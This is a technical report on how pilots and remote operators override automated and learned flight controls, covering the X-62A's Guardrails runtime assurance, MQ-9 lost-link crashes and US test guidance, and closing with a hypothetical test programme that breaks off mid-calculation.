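The aircraft bounced because Guardrails blended the pilot's command with the backup's. Near the limit, λ rose and the backup pushed the aircraft away, then λ fell and the pilot's command pushed it back. The engineers could have reduced the bouncing by giving the backup more authority, but they considered it more important to leave the pilot some control. They also report that Guardrails began to act relatively far from the floor, which reduced the airspace the pilot could use.

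#### How much the tests prove

With 14 successes in 14 attempts, the true failure rate could still be almost one in five, at 95 per cent confidence. Even this limit assumes that the scenarios were a random sample of flying, but the test team chose them. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) notes that developmental flight tests can include only a few encounters, and that developers do not intend them to show that a system meets rigorous safety requirements.

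The main argument for the method is mathematical. If the model of the aircraft is accurate, the blended command keeps the aircraft in the safe set whatever the primary controller commands. The flights showed that the model was close enough to the real aircraft for these limits.

A person flew the aircraft in every test. The proof applies equally to a pilot and a neural network, but a network can change its command much faster than a pilot can. An error in the model of the aircraft's response might matter more with a network in control, so testers would need to repeat the attacks with a learned controller before relying on Guardrails to contain one.

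### What counts as an override when control shifts gradually

An F-16 pilot can interrupt an Auto GCAS recovery because the recovery is a separate manoeuvre with a beginning and an end. Guardrails has no such manoeuvre to interrupt. At λ = 0.25, the pilot is still flying, but the aircraft does only part of what the pilot commands.

To go past the limit, the pilot has to disengage Guardrails, which this report calls switching it off. Moving the stick doesn't override it. As the pilot pushes towards the limit, the software cancels more and more of the input. The pilot regains authority by steering away, but only because that is what the software required.

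#### Whether the pilot can feel it

Singletary and colleagues wanted the g command to change smoothly and slowly enough that the pilot would feel nothing abrupt. They also adjusted the backup turn after asking pilots how it felt. These choices make the aircraft pleasant to fly but can make it harder for the pilot to recognise when the automation has intervened.

The pilots in these tests knew where each limit was and were trying to hit it. A pilot who had forgotten about a geofence might notice only that the aircraft was rolling sluggishly, and might suspect a control fault or a strong wind. When λ is close to 1 and the aircraft is banking against the stick, the pilot will notice that something is wrong but may not know the cause. The 737 MAX crews also felt their aircraft moving against their commands, and most of them never identified the function responsible.

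A cue in the cockpit could solve much of this, but Singletary and colleagues do not describe one. Hobbs and colleagues' hazard analysis of a similar flight test, in which a neural network would fly in formation, includes a status signal that shows the crew whether the runtime assurance software is active, intervening, off or faulty. With blending, "intervening" covers everything from a slight correction to a complete takeover. The crew would also need to see which limit is responsible and how much authority they have left.

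#### How a pilot disengages it

About 40 seconds after Guardrails began to intervene in the combined geofence and floor test, a pilot took control, which ended the run. The measured g then no longer followed the software's command. This is good evidence that disengagement works in flight, although Singletary and colleagues do not describe the switch or say which of the two pilots used it.

The X-62A handles like an ordinary F-16 after a disengagement because, as Calspan explains, the test software runs alongside the original flight control computer and never replaces it.

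In the hazard analysis, the safety pilot's takeover signal passes through the monitor that runs the aircraft's safety trips. That monitor sets a selector, which connects either the experimental software or the pilot to the aircraft. A fault in the monitor could therefore also block the pilot's takeover. Hobbs and colleagues require the selector to default to the safety pilot if it has a fault or receives no signal from the runtime assurance software. They also want the pilot's control signals to have redundant paths, probably two to four.

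They also identify human errors. A safety pilot may take over too late because of distraction or losing sight of the other aircraft, or too early because of not knowing the software's limits. Their remedies are to end the test if the pilot becomes distracted and to review the limits in the briefing before every flight.

The safety pilot's seat affects what that pilot can see. The hazard analysis puts the safety pilot in the front seat, while FlightGlobal describes a rear seat with a repeater of the front pilot's head-up display. A rear-seat pilot who relies on repeated displays would especially need them to show the status signal.

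### Abrupt switching compared with blending

The X-62A has both kinds of protection, because the safety trips stay active while Guardrails runs. Bill Gray told The Air Current that a trip can be "disconcerting". Nobody aboard could mistake it for normal flying, though. Auto GCAS is also easy to recognise, because it always flies the same manoeuvre and announces it.

Abrupt switching is therefore easier for the pilot to recognise, and it gives the pilot a clear moment to decide whether the automation is wrong. With blending, the pilot may have lost half of the authority before realising there is a decision to make.

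The comparison on protection is closer. A switching system can leave the pilot in full control until the last moment, which suits rare, brief dangers such as a near collision with a hillside. But if the aircraft stays near the limit, the system can switch rapidly between the two controllers, which Hobbs and colleagues warn can wear out the machinery that moves the controls and interrupt other equipment. Auto GCAS avoids the rapid switching by holding its recovery until the aircraft is clear of the terrain, but the pilot cannot continue the mission in the meantime.

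Blending works better when a pilot needs to stay close to a limit. In the geofence test, the X-62A flew along the boundary while the pilot kept trying to cross it. A safety trip would have ended that run. One aim of the g-limit test was to prevent trips by stopping the pilot's command before it grew large enough to cause one.

The drawback of gradual systems is that they start intervening earlier. Hobbs and colleagues compared a switching system with an optimisation-based filter in a simple simulation of a vehicle accelerating towards a barrier. The filter was smoother but slightly more cautious. Guardrails had the same drawback at the altitude floor.

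The two methods can work together, with blending for ordinary limits and an abrupt takeover if blending fails. The engineers must then leave enough margin between the two sets of limits. If Guardrails let the aircraft reach 4.3 g and a safety trip acted at 4.2 g (invented figures), a small, harmless overshoot would disconnect the software that was limiting the pilot.

### Conditions for the guarantee

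The mathematical guarantee applies to the model, so it protects the real aircraft only as far as the model matches it. An overshoot of a fraction of a g is harmless when the limit is 4 g and the F-16 can pull more than 8. The same proportional error in predicted height could be fatal if the floor were 100 feet above real ground. The backup turn also takes many seconds, and Hobbs and colleagues note that longer predictions are more sensitive to errors.

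The sensors also have to be right. At Smolensk, someone changed the altimeter setting, which raised its reading by about 165 metres. A floor based on that reading would have been about 165 metres too low, and the software would still have calculated that the aircraft was safe. An altimeter that read too low would make the software take authority away from a pilot who was nowhere near a limit. Hobbs and colleagues want the software to check its inputs against their recent history and the aircraft's known capabilities, and to alert the safety pilot if the inputs look unreasonable. A slow drift or a plausible wrong setting could still pass this check.

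The aircraft must also be able to fly the backup manoeuvre. The turn used on the X-62A assumes that the aircraft is upright, with less than 90 degrees of bank, but fighter pilots often fly upside down in combat. The turn also requires enough speed. The maximum g a wing can produce is proportional to the square of airspeed, so an aircraft that can pull at most 4 g can pull only about 2 g after losing 30 per cent of its speed, too little to hold a level turn at 75 degrees of bank. Since Guardrails did not control speed, the speed losses in the tests are a more serious limitation than the bouncing.

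The flights did not include collision avoidance with other aircraft, so the backup could have taken the aircraft towards a wingman, as with Auto GCAS. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding the distance between aircraft to the safety function, along with an evasive backup manoeuvre.

### Whether a pilot should be able to cancel a limit in combat

A limit that makes sense in training can be harmful in a fight. Suppose, using invented figures, that turning harder than a 4 g limit allows would lower the chance of being shot down from 30 to 20 per cent, but carry a 3 per cent chance of blacking out. The pilot should cancel the limit, because doing so would save ten aircraft in every hundred such encounters and lose at most three to blackouts. On a training flight with no missile, cancelling it would add the same risk of blacking out without saving any aircraft.

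Bad data gives the pilot another reason to cancel. In the last seconds above real ground, a pilot who sees that the software has the wrong altitude will want all the g available. Pulling out of a 30-degree dive at 450 knots takes about 780 feet at 4 g but only 340 feet at 8 g. The testers of the AFTI F-16 let pilots pull harder than the autopilot even while locking out their roll inputs, but a fixed g-limit does not.

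The argument against letting pilots cancel limits is that they are most likely to misjudge their height or their tolerance for g in combat. A pilot concentrating on a missile may cancel a limit out of frustration and forget to restore it. Some limits also protect people outside the aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues point out that entering prohibited airspace might look like aggression to another country and provoke a response, so a commander may not want to leave that decision to one pilot.

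These arguments favour separate controls for different limits. A pilot evading a missile has good reason to cancel the g-limit but almost never has a reason to fly into the ground. Leaving the ground protection on would also make cancelling the g-limit less dangerous, because the protection could recover the aircraft if the pilot blacked out. Several switches would be too many to use during a fight, so it would be more practical for the pilot to choose a combat setting beforehand and have one deliberate action that disengages everything if the software is clearly wrong.

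Re-engaging the limits needs as much care as cancelling them. If the pilot has flown past a limit, the predicted margin is no longer positive, so the formula sets λ to 1 and the pilot loses all authority at once. The backup turn then starts from a state outside the safe set, where the mathematical guarantee doesn't apply. Hobbs and colleagues require the cockpit interface to check whether the aircraft is outside the limits and warn the crew before they re-engage them. In combat it would be safer to block re-engagement until the aircraft is back inside the limits, because a pilot under fire could easily miss the warning.

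## Overriding uncrewed aircraft over a data link

An F-16 pilot feels Auto GCAS pull the nose up and can stop it with a switch on the stick. The pilot of an MQ-9 Reaper, an armed surveillance drone, sits in a ground control station and cannot feel the aircraft pitch or slow. The pilot receives all information about the aircraft, and sends it every command, by radio. The signals can arrive late, and jamming or a damaged cable can cut them off.

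The uplink, which carries commands to the aircraft, and the downlink, which returns pictures and instrument readings, can also fail separately. Without an uplink, the crew can't control the aircraft, although they can still watch it. If they lose only the downlink, they can still send commands but can't see the result. AFSOC, the US Air Force's special operations command, describes an MQ-9 whose crew lost the downlink during take-off in June 2021. The aircraft was pulling to the left, nobody corrected it, and it crashed before leaving the ground.

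### From noticing a problem to the aircraft's response

Beyond direct radio range, commands travel through ground networks and a satellite. Thirtyacre's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft C2 Latency during Air-to-Air Combat* gives a one-way delay of 0.25 to 1.0 seconds, but that range comes from a 2005 report, and newer links may be faster. *Capability Provides Global Coverage That Enables Operations Anywhere in the World*, a statement by the manufacturer General Atomics, reports that low-orbit satellites significantly reduced the delay in early MQ-9A tests.

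An override over such a link goes through these steps:

1. The aircraft does something wrong, and its sensors record it.
2. The picture and readings reach the operator 0.25 to 1.0 seconds later.
3. The operator notices, works out what is happening and decides what to do.
4. The command takes another 0.25 to 1.0 seconds to reach the aircraft.
5. The aircraft's software accepts the command, and the aircraft starts to respond.
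6. The operator sees the response after a further 0.25 to 1.0 seconds.

If the operator needs three seconds for the third step, the command arrives 3.5 to 5 seconds after the problem begins. An aircraft descending at 200 feet per second loses 700 to 1,000 feet in that time. An operator who sent a mistaken command would need another 0.5 to 2.0 seconds of link time to see its effect and send a correction. Auto GCAS often leaves less than 1.5 seconds to restart an interrupted recovery, so an interrupt switch like the F-16's would be much more dangerous over a slow satellite link.

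Delay is most harmful when the operator has to fly the aircraft continuously. Thirtyacre had 29 fighter pilots fly 348 simulated dogfights with round-trip delays of up to 1.25 seconds. Pilots often did not notice a delay of 0.25 seconds. At 0.75 seconds and above, their airspeed varied widely because the delay also affected the throttle. In preliminary trials at 1.5 seconds or more, pilots often hit the ground. Thirtyacre concludes that manual control is acceptable with delays up to 0.25 seconds and unacceptable above 1.25 seconds.

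By that standard, a satellite round trip of 0.5 to 2.0 seconds is at best tolerable and at worst too slow for flying by hand. A dogfight is harder than most flying, so the limits may be too strict for a gentle descent. Faster video would solve only part of the problem. In a remote-control experiment, *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) found that delaying the commands by less than about a tenth of a second made control less stable, even though the video delay stayed the same.

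### A fallback chosen before the link fails

An uncrewed aircraft needs instructions to follow when its operator cannot control it. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* on a 2023 crash in Japan describes how the MQ-9 responds to a lost link. If the uplink is down for longer than a set time, the flight computer takes over. A low-flying aircraft climbs to a preset altitude on a preset heading, usually the runway's. It then flies a stored route called its "emergency mission".

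Nobody can correct that route after the link is lost, so the crew have to choose it beforehand and update it as the aircraft moves. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report* describes an MQ-9 crew who lost contact before they had set an emergency mission. The aircraft circled over water for more than two hours until it ran out of fuel. Investigators concluded that a stored route home would have saved the aircraft.

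A stored route doesn't help if the aircraft never starts it. Air Force Times' *that second predator crash in four days back in 2017* (2019) reports that an MQ-1 Predator, the Reaper's smaller predecessor, lost its satellite link over Turkey and crashed without attempting its emergency mission. An enemy who can jam the link can also choose when the aircraft abandons its task and starts a route that the crew planned for other circumstances.

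### The MQ-9 crash at Kanoya, 2023

On 22 August 2023 an MQ-9A was landing at Kanoya Air Base in Japan. The aircraft was too high for an automatic landing, so the pilot landed it manually. He was using a direct radio link, so satellite delay did not affect what followed.

| Time (UTC) | Aircraft | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| 02:02:11 | Touches down | Pilot moves throttle lever to idle |
| 02:02:14 | Loses uplink; lost-link software commands full power | Hear a beep, see a red "uplink lost" warning and a change of camera |
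| 02:02:23 | Lifts off | Throttle lever still at idle |
| 02:02:29 | Regains uplink; engine goes to idle | Lever unchanged |
| 02:02:33 | Reaches its highest point and stalls | Lever unchanged |
| 02:02:40 | Descending | Pilot selects full throttle and pitches up steeply |
| 02:02:44 | Hits the runway | |

The crash destroyed the $21.5 million aircraft but hurt nobody. The lost-link software had lifted the aircraft off the runway as intended, and the aircraft would probably have climbed away if the uplink had not returned. But the software was designed to return control to the pilot as soon as the uplink came back, and his lever was still where he had put it for the landing.

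As a standard precaution against this, MQ-9 crews were supposed to push the throttle forward to match the automatic go-around, or switch off the ground antenna so that the link could not return. The sensor operator, the second crew member, had to check the throttle and pitch settings. Crews discussed the procedure before each departure or arrival, and this crew had experienced link problems daily.

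The board president, Lieutenant Colonel Christopher Henderson, found two causes: the loss of the uplink and the crew's failure to carry out and check the go-around procedure. He also named three contributing factors. A damaged antenna cable and faults in the ground equipment had weakened the link, the crew overlooked the warnings, and the pilot worsened the stall by pitching up too steeply.

Henderson's finding about the warnings is open to question. He used a category for people who disregard a warning they have "accurately perceived and understood", but by his own account, the crew realised that the aircraft was going around but not that lost-link software was flying it. That sounds more like confusion about which mode the aircraft was in.

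The criticism of the crew is still fair, since they had 15 seconds to move one lever before the link returned. But Henderson did not list the automatic return of control as a cause, even though it cut the power just after lift-off. The lever was still in its landing position, so the returning link overrode the go-around without the pilot deciding to do so. Engineers could prevent this by having the software continue the climb until the pilot matches the throttle or deliberately accepts control. This would briefly delay a pilot when the automatic behaviour was dangerous, but pressing a single button would take far less time than this crew needed to notice the problem.

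#### An earlier crash with the throttle at idle

An MQ-1B crew had lost an aircraft in a similar way on 8 March 2016. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2017), the pilot's console froze as the crew lost the link in both directions. They switched control to the sensor operator's console, where the lever that had controlled the camera's zoom became the throttle and was at idle.

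Both links returned for a few seconds, and the display showed the aircraft flying its emergency mission. Staff at the satellite station then cut the command uplink, which should have kept the aircraft on that route. An instructor in the control station asked them to restore it. The uplink came back but the downlink did not, so the crew believed the aircraft was still flying home by itself. But it had turned back to its earlier heading and was descending to maintain airspeed with the engine at idle. It probably hit the ground about 15 minutes after the crew switched consoles.

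This board blamed the lack of any clear sign that the uplink was working, together with the idle throttle and the airspeed setting. It also criticised the checklists, one of which did not tell the crew to match the throttles before switching. The Kanoya crew had a procedure for matching the throttle but did not follow it, so a written procedure is a weak safeguard against an old lever position taking effect when the link returns.

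### Returning control or selecting another automatic behaviour

At Kanoya, the restored link gave the pilot direct control of the engine and pitch. On other uncrewed aircraft, or in other modes, an override only replaces one automatic behaviour with another, for example by ordering a new route. This kind of override tolerates delay much better, because the aircraft keeps itself stable and a one-second delay rarely matters when changing route. *Potential Data Link Candidates for Civilian Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2019) similarly distinguishes real-time piloting, which satellite delay makes less practical, from monitoring, which a remote pilot can still do.

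The operator must then know what the new behaviour will do from the aircraft's present position. A crew flying an RQ-4B Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, got this wrong near Grand Forks, North Dakota, on 6 August 2021. Air Combat Command's *RQ-4B Accident Investigation Report Released* reports that a workstation froze and the aircraft began a stored route back to base. The pilot didn't disconnect the ground link in time, so the aircraft did not descend as planned and started its missed-approach route instead.

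A second crew took over for the landing. Their pilot commanded a change of altitude instead of the new route the aircraft needed, which left it about 4,000 feet too high at the last waypoint before the runway. Neither he nor his instructor noticed the error or knew that the missed-approach logic required a new route at that point. The aircraft flew past the base and crashed in a field 6.8 miles north of the runway. The board president found that the pilot's choice of commands and the instructor's failure to correct him caused the crash.

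The first workstation froze at about 6:16 in the morning, and CHIRP's *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation (Abridged)* gives the time of impact as 7:27. The Global Hawk crews had over an hour to deal with the problem, compared with 30 seconds at Kanoya, but the extra time did not help the crew that misunderstood what its command would do.

Returning control to the pilot suits a fast, direct link and a pilot who is already watching, because a person can respond in ways nobody planned. Over a slow satellite link, it is usually safer for the pilot to select another automated behaviour, provided the display shows where the aircraft will go before the pilot confirms the command. However, selecting another behaviour can't fix an autopilot fault if the same autopilot has to fly it.

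### The Collaborative Combat Aircraft prototypes

Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) are uncrewed jets that the US Air Force plans to fly alongside crewed fighters. General Atomics builds the YFQ-42A Vengeance, and Anduril builds the YFQ-44A Fury. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* explains that the programme divides the software into two parts. Flight autonomy, which includes the autopilot, keeps the aircraft flying. Mission autonomy turns a person's basic directions into specific manoeuvres and passes them to flight autonomy to carry out.

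#### How operators give commands

The Air Force announced in October 2026 that an F-22 pilot had directed a single YFQ-44A in flight. ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test* reports that the pilot sent broad tactical instructions, which the aircraft's software converted into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. The pilot never flew the YFQ-44A directly. According to DonanımHaber's *ABD, yeni nesil havacılık paradigmasını test etti*, the instructions included an updated mission plan sent over a tactical data link.

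Shield AI said that its Hivemind mission software handled changes during a YFQ-44A flight (Taylor, 2026, *Autonomy software flight test completed on YFQ-44A aircraft by Shield AI*). Anduril confirmed in September that the Fury had flown with F-35s but said that the F-35s had not controlled it, according to Centrum.cz's *Dron Fury amerického letectva odpálil ostrou raketu*. The article adds that a Fury operator assigns tasks, supervises them and steps in when needed. At a July exercise, one airman learned within hours to launch and recover the aircraft, while other team members ran the mission.

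ExecutiveGov describes how the F-22 pilot gave orders, but not how the pilot would have stopped one. DonanımHaber notes that full details of the cockpit layout and commands are not public. Stopping an order could mean calling off an attack, sending the uncrewed aircraft to a holding area, handing it to a ground operator or ending the flight, and each leaves the aircraft in a different state. DonanımHaber also says the Air Force still has to test how the uncrewed aircraft behave under jamming and after losing contact.

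Operators will find it harder to notice problems when they supervise several aircraft. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reports that Hivemind flew CCAs in formation in tests announced in November. If one operator checked four aircraft in turn for five seconds each, each aircraft would go unwatched for 15 seconds at a time. At Kanoya, the MQ-9 lost its link, took off again and regained the link, all in 15 seconds.

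#### The YFQ-42A crash

A YFQ-42A crashed on 6 April 2026, shortly after taking off from a General Atomics-owned airport in the California desert. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. The company's *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to an autopilot that miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. General Atomics president David Alexander told Aviation Week that the fault came from a newly designed autopilot (*General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*). The company said it had reviewed the accident with the Air Force and changed the software. Flights resumed in May.

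The explanation of the autopilot error comes from General Atomics' account of the joint review. The Air Force's comments were more general. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees its fighter programmes, said that the team had "identified a risk, learned from the data" and cleared the aircraft to fly again.

Neither General Atomics nor Air & Space Forces Magazine mentions whether an operator tried to intervene. A new order to the mission software would probably not have helped, because the same faulty autopilot would have carried it out. To survive, the aircraft would probably have needed a backup controller that did not rely on the same weight and balance calculation.

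## Testing override paths: current US guidance and a worked test programme

The US Department of Defense requires that operators be able to disengage an AI function, and in February 2025 it published advice on how testers should check this. The advice lists what to examine, but testers must choose the trials and the pass marks, and what a pass shows depends on those choices. Boeing's MCAS simulations and the C-130J's acceptance flights both went well, but they left out conditions that mattered in the later crashes.

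### What testers have to check

In its guidebook for AI-enabled systems, the Department of Defense asks testers to plan for four tasks: finding and diagnosing undesired behaviour, estimating the system's potential for it, evaluating how well people and the AI work together, and assessing the means of disengaging or deactivating the system. Testing only whether the off switch works covers just part of the fourth task.

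The department adds six checks for runtime assurance, which correspond fairly well to the six assumptions behind override:

| What testers verify | Assumption |
|---|---|
| The monitor can tell in real time whether the learned model is dependable | Recognition, by software |
| Switching to the alternate controller and back is timely, effective and reliable | Time, mechanism |
| The alternate controller performs adequately when it takes over | Fallback |
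| No harmful behaviour emerges from interactions between the parts | Separability |
| If a person is the alternate, attention, fatigue, response time and bias cause no problems | Time, judgement |
| The whole system works with the power and cooling available | Mechanism |

The fifth check treats the pilot as another backup controller, whose response time testers have to measure.

The department also suggests how a monitor might assess whether the learned model is reliable. It can check whether the aircraft is in a state that was rare in training, whether the input or output lies outside the range seen in training, and whether a tiny change in the input would sharply change the output. Testers can turn each check into a trial, for example by flying in an unusual state and seeing whether the monitor reacts.

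Average and worst-case performance need separate tests, because a learned model's output may change suddenly between test conditions, so engineers can't safely interpolate. The department therefore recommends also searching for failures, using each result to choose the next test. In override tests, testers should search for failures that are hard to stop, such as a slight descent at 500 feet, which is harder to notice and survive than a violent roll at 20,000 feet.

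The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, adds rules for autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems, including armed crewed aircraft. It mainly addresses unintended attacks, so it is of limited help in testing a function that might fly the aircraft into terrain. Before a weapon enters service, a review must confirm that testing is complete and that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, a plain-text copy of the directive, shows that it also requires a new senior review if the algorithms change substantially.

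The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) sets procedures for operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Operational tests check whether a system works for its users in realistic conditions. Line pilots should replace test pilots at this stage of testing an override.

Engineers also have to show that the aircraft is airworthy. The 2014 military handbook for this, MIL-HDBK-516C, lists criteria for areas such as flight controls, software and system safety, and engineers tailor these criteria to each aircraft. The Department of Defense's AI guidebook notes that runtime assurance affects airworthiness certification and advises testers to warn developers early that this could add cost and delay.

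### How a function's authority affects its testing

The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E, 2012) is the military standard for finding hazards and reducing their risk. Engineers using it assess software by considering how severe an accident would be and how much control the software has. They can't rely only on an estimated probability of failure, because software is usually specific to one application and has no useful failure history.

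The standard has five categories of control, which Smith (2012), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reproduces in full. They depend heavily on whether anyone or anything can intervene:

| Category | What the software does | What intervention can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment | No planned way to detect a fault and intervene safely |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment, or displays information on which the operator must act at once | Independent safety mechanisms have time to act, or the operator has time to respond to the display |
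| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another controller must complete, or informs critical decisions | Several independent safeguards cover each hazard |
| 4. Influential | Gives safety-related information | The operator does not have to act on it to avoid an accident |
| 5. No safety impact | Has no control over hazardous equipment and gives no safety information | Not needed |

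A terrain warning system can fall into category 2 even though it never moves the controls, because a crew flying in cloud may need its warning to avoid a crash. A function may therefore need rigorous testing even if crews can ignore it.

Engineers combine the category with the severity of the accident to get a criticality index. Index 1, the most demanding, requires analysis of the requirements, architecture, design and code, and in-depth safety testing. The 2012 edition classes an accident as catastrophic if it could kill someone or cost at least $10 million, so the loss of almost any modern fighter counts as catastrophic.

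For a catastrophic accident, categories 1 and 2 both lead to index 1, so adding a pilot override that moves a function from category 1 to category 2 doesn't reduce the work. Category 3 requires several independent safeguards and leads to index 2, which drops only the code analysis.

The standard predates the current use of neural networks in aircraft. *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (Mutuel, 2024) describes work by the US Army's aviation safety office on adapting risk assessment to such software.

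### Which rules had changed by late 2026

The February 2025 guidebook is a first version. Jordan and Sparrow (2025) invited people to help with a second in their briefing on its contents, *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*. In early 2026, the department, which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War, still listed the first version among its guidance on the page for its *DT&E of Software Guidebook*.

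The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) followed in September. It covers systems that act without continuous human control, such as Collaborative Combat Aircraft, but excludes the automation of tasks in human-operated systems. Testers of a learned function in a crewed fighter should therefore start with the February guidebook. The September guidebook warns that removing the operator shifts responsibility for safety towards designers, developers and testers.

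A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and annual reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* gives the deadline as early September. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued for tighter definitions. The department does not appear to have published a new text by early December, so testers still have to work from the 2023 version.

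Congress may add requirements. A June 2026 Senate bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) would make it department policy to use autonomy and AI as much as practicable while keeping "continuous and rigorous human oversight". If Congress passed that wording, testers would have to define "continuous" for a single-seat fighter whose pilot can black out. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee has also approved provisions on autonomous weapons.

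MIL-STD-882E remains in use with one amendment, from September 2023. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, link that amendment to the department's plan for reducing civilian harm. They report that a working group found 62 gaps in the standard, which could lead to a new edition. GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) lists the amended version as the latest, and the Department of the Air Force (2026) still cited MIL-STD-882E in a safety supplement dated 1 May.

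### A hypothetical low-flying function

Suppose a neural network flies a single-seat fighter through valleys at 500 feet and 450 knots while the pilot works the sensors and radio. The pilot can interrupt the network by pressing a paddle switch. A simple rule-based autopilot then rolls the wings level and climbs until the pilot moves the stick. A separate switch turns the network off until the pilot re-engages it.

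The fighter also has rule-based ground collision avoidance like the F-16's. Testers should run the override trials with and without it, because a navigation failure could disable the collision avoidance as well as give the network wrong data.

The pass marks in the tests below are invented. A real programme would derive its own from the accident rate it is willing to accept and set them before seeing any results.

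### Testing the aircraft

| State of the function | What testers do | Assumption | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Fly ordinary routes and ask pilots at random moments what the network is doing | Recognition | At least 95% of answers are correct |
| Off | Fly the same routes by hand and with the simple autopilot | Separability | Every pilot stays within the height and speed limits, and no other system loses data it needs |
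| Interrupted mid-manoeuvre | Press the paddle switch at random points in turns, climbs and descents | Fallback | All 299 recoveries clear the ground by 100 feet without exceeding an aircraft limit |
| Failed silently | Freeze the terrain data or the network's last command, with no added alert | Recognition, time | At least 99% of pilots interrupt in time |
| Failed with its computer locked | Hold an extreme command, then press each switch | Mechanism | The network loses control within 0.1 seconds every time |
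| Re-engaged | Switch the network back on with the throttle, stick or flight path out of step with its commands | Fallback, mechanism | No abrupt change, and no re-engagement outside safe limits |

Testers also count nuisance behaviour in the runs with the function on. The Department of Defense's AI guidebook gives the example of a chemical detector trained mainly to avoid missing an attack, which produces so many false alarms that soldiers may be unable to use it. Similarly, a network trained mainly to avoid the ground in low-level flight could climb so often that it exposes the aircraft to radar, giving pilots a reason to switch it off.

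Switching the function off can also remove something the pilot needs, as the 737 MAX's cutout switches removed electric trim. Before the flight, testers should therefore trace every output of the network and check how switching the function off affects each display, warning or control that uses that output.

The interruption tests need difficult starting conditions. A climb that works from level flight may fail when the aircraft is slow, banked at 60 degrees and slightly nose-down. Testers can run the 299 random starts in a simulator, then fly a dozen of the worst with the terrain raised artificially in software, as the F-16 team did in 1998. If the simulated and real recoveries differ much, the simulator results don't count until engineers have explained why.

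To simulate a silent failure properly, testers have to reproduce every effect of the chosen fault, which Boeing's MCAS simulations did not do. A frozen terrain database might leave the pilot's map looking normal, while a failed navigation unit might freeze the map and set off several alerts.

Testers also need to freeze the network's computer, in case the switch depends on it. They should try the switch during a restart, with the data connection overloaded and with one power supply missing. Even a redundant switch may not work if both of its signals pass through the same unit and that unit fails.

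The re-engagement tests should include the kind of throttle mismatch that destroyed the MQ-9 at Kanoya. Testers should also try switching the network on when the aircraft is already below its minimum height. The network should stay off, and the pilot should be able to see why.

### Testing the operator

| Condition of the pilot | Set-up | Assumption | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwarned | The pilot expects a test of radar displays; the network fails once, late in the session | Recognition | At least 99% interrupt within the time limit |
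| Busy | The pilot is tracking two aircraft and answering the radio when the network fails | Time | The same limit, with no allowance for the extra work |
| Disoriented | The horizon display is wrong, and the network correctly starts a climb | Judgement | Mistaken interrupts cost fewer aircraft than correct ones save |
| Wrong about the height | The altimeter reads 500 feet too high, and the network correctly starts a climb | Judgement | The same comparison, for this condition alone |
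| Unconscious | The pilot makes no input after the network fails | No override possible | Automatic protection recovers the aircraft every time |

Unwarned trials should be run in a simulator, because surprising a pilot with a real failure at 500 feet would be dangerous. They are hard to repeat with the same pilot, who will expect another failure after seeing the first. Researchers should therefore base the main result on each pilot's response to the first failure and analyse later responses separately. They would need the pilots' general consent to being misled about the purpose of the session, and should explain the real purpose afterwards.

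The radar task needs to matter to the busy pilots. If they can drop it without consequence, they will watch the network more closely than they would on a mission. Testers could score the task and tell pilots that the sortie's success depends on it.

Disoriented and mistaken pilots show how often the override makes things worse. The earlier comparison of *fc* (harmful manoeuvres stopped) with *tw* (correct ones stopped by mistake) sets the limit. Suppose 1,000 simulated hours contain two harmful manoeuvres and 400 climbs that the aircraft needs to avoid the ground. If pilots stop 90 per cent of the harmful ones, they save 1.8 aircraft. Mistaken interrupts that end in a crash must then affect fewer than

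1.8 / 400 = 0.45 per cent

of the needed climbs, or the switch loses more aircraft than it saves.

This is a demanding target, but the fallback makes it easier to meet. The simple autopilot keeps climbing after an interrupt, so a mistaken press does no harm unless the pilot then pushes the aircraft back down. The same mistake would be more dangerous on the F-16, where an interrupt returns control straight to the pilot. Testers still have to count how many disoriented pilots leave the stick alone, rather than assume that they will.

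The group should consist of pilots from ordinary squadrons, including recently qualified ones, while test pilots help to design the failures.

### The time budget

An override works only if

noticing + deciding + acting + recovering < time available.

The clock starts when the network first does something wrong, which may be before the pilot can see any sign of it. Starting it at an alert would leave any delay in the alert out of the measurement.

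Suppose the ground ahead begins to rise at 10 degrees and the network fails to climb. At 450 knots the aircraft covers about 760 feet per second, so the gap to the ground shrinks by

760 × tan 10° ≈ 134 feet per second.

An aircraft 500 feet up would hit the slope in 3.7 seconds. If the recovery takes *d* seconds to begin and then pulls the aircraft away from the slope with acceleration *a*, its cost in time at a closing speed *u* is

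*d* + *u* / (2*a*).

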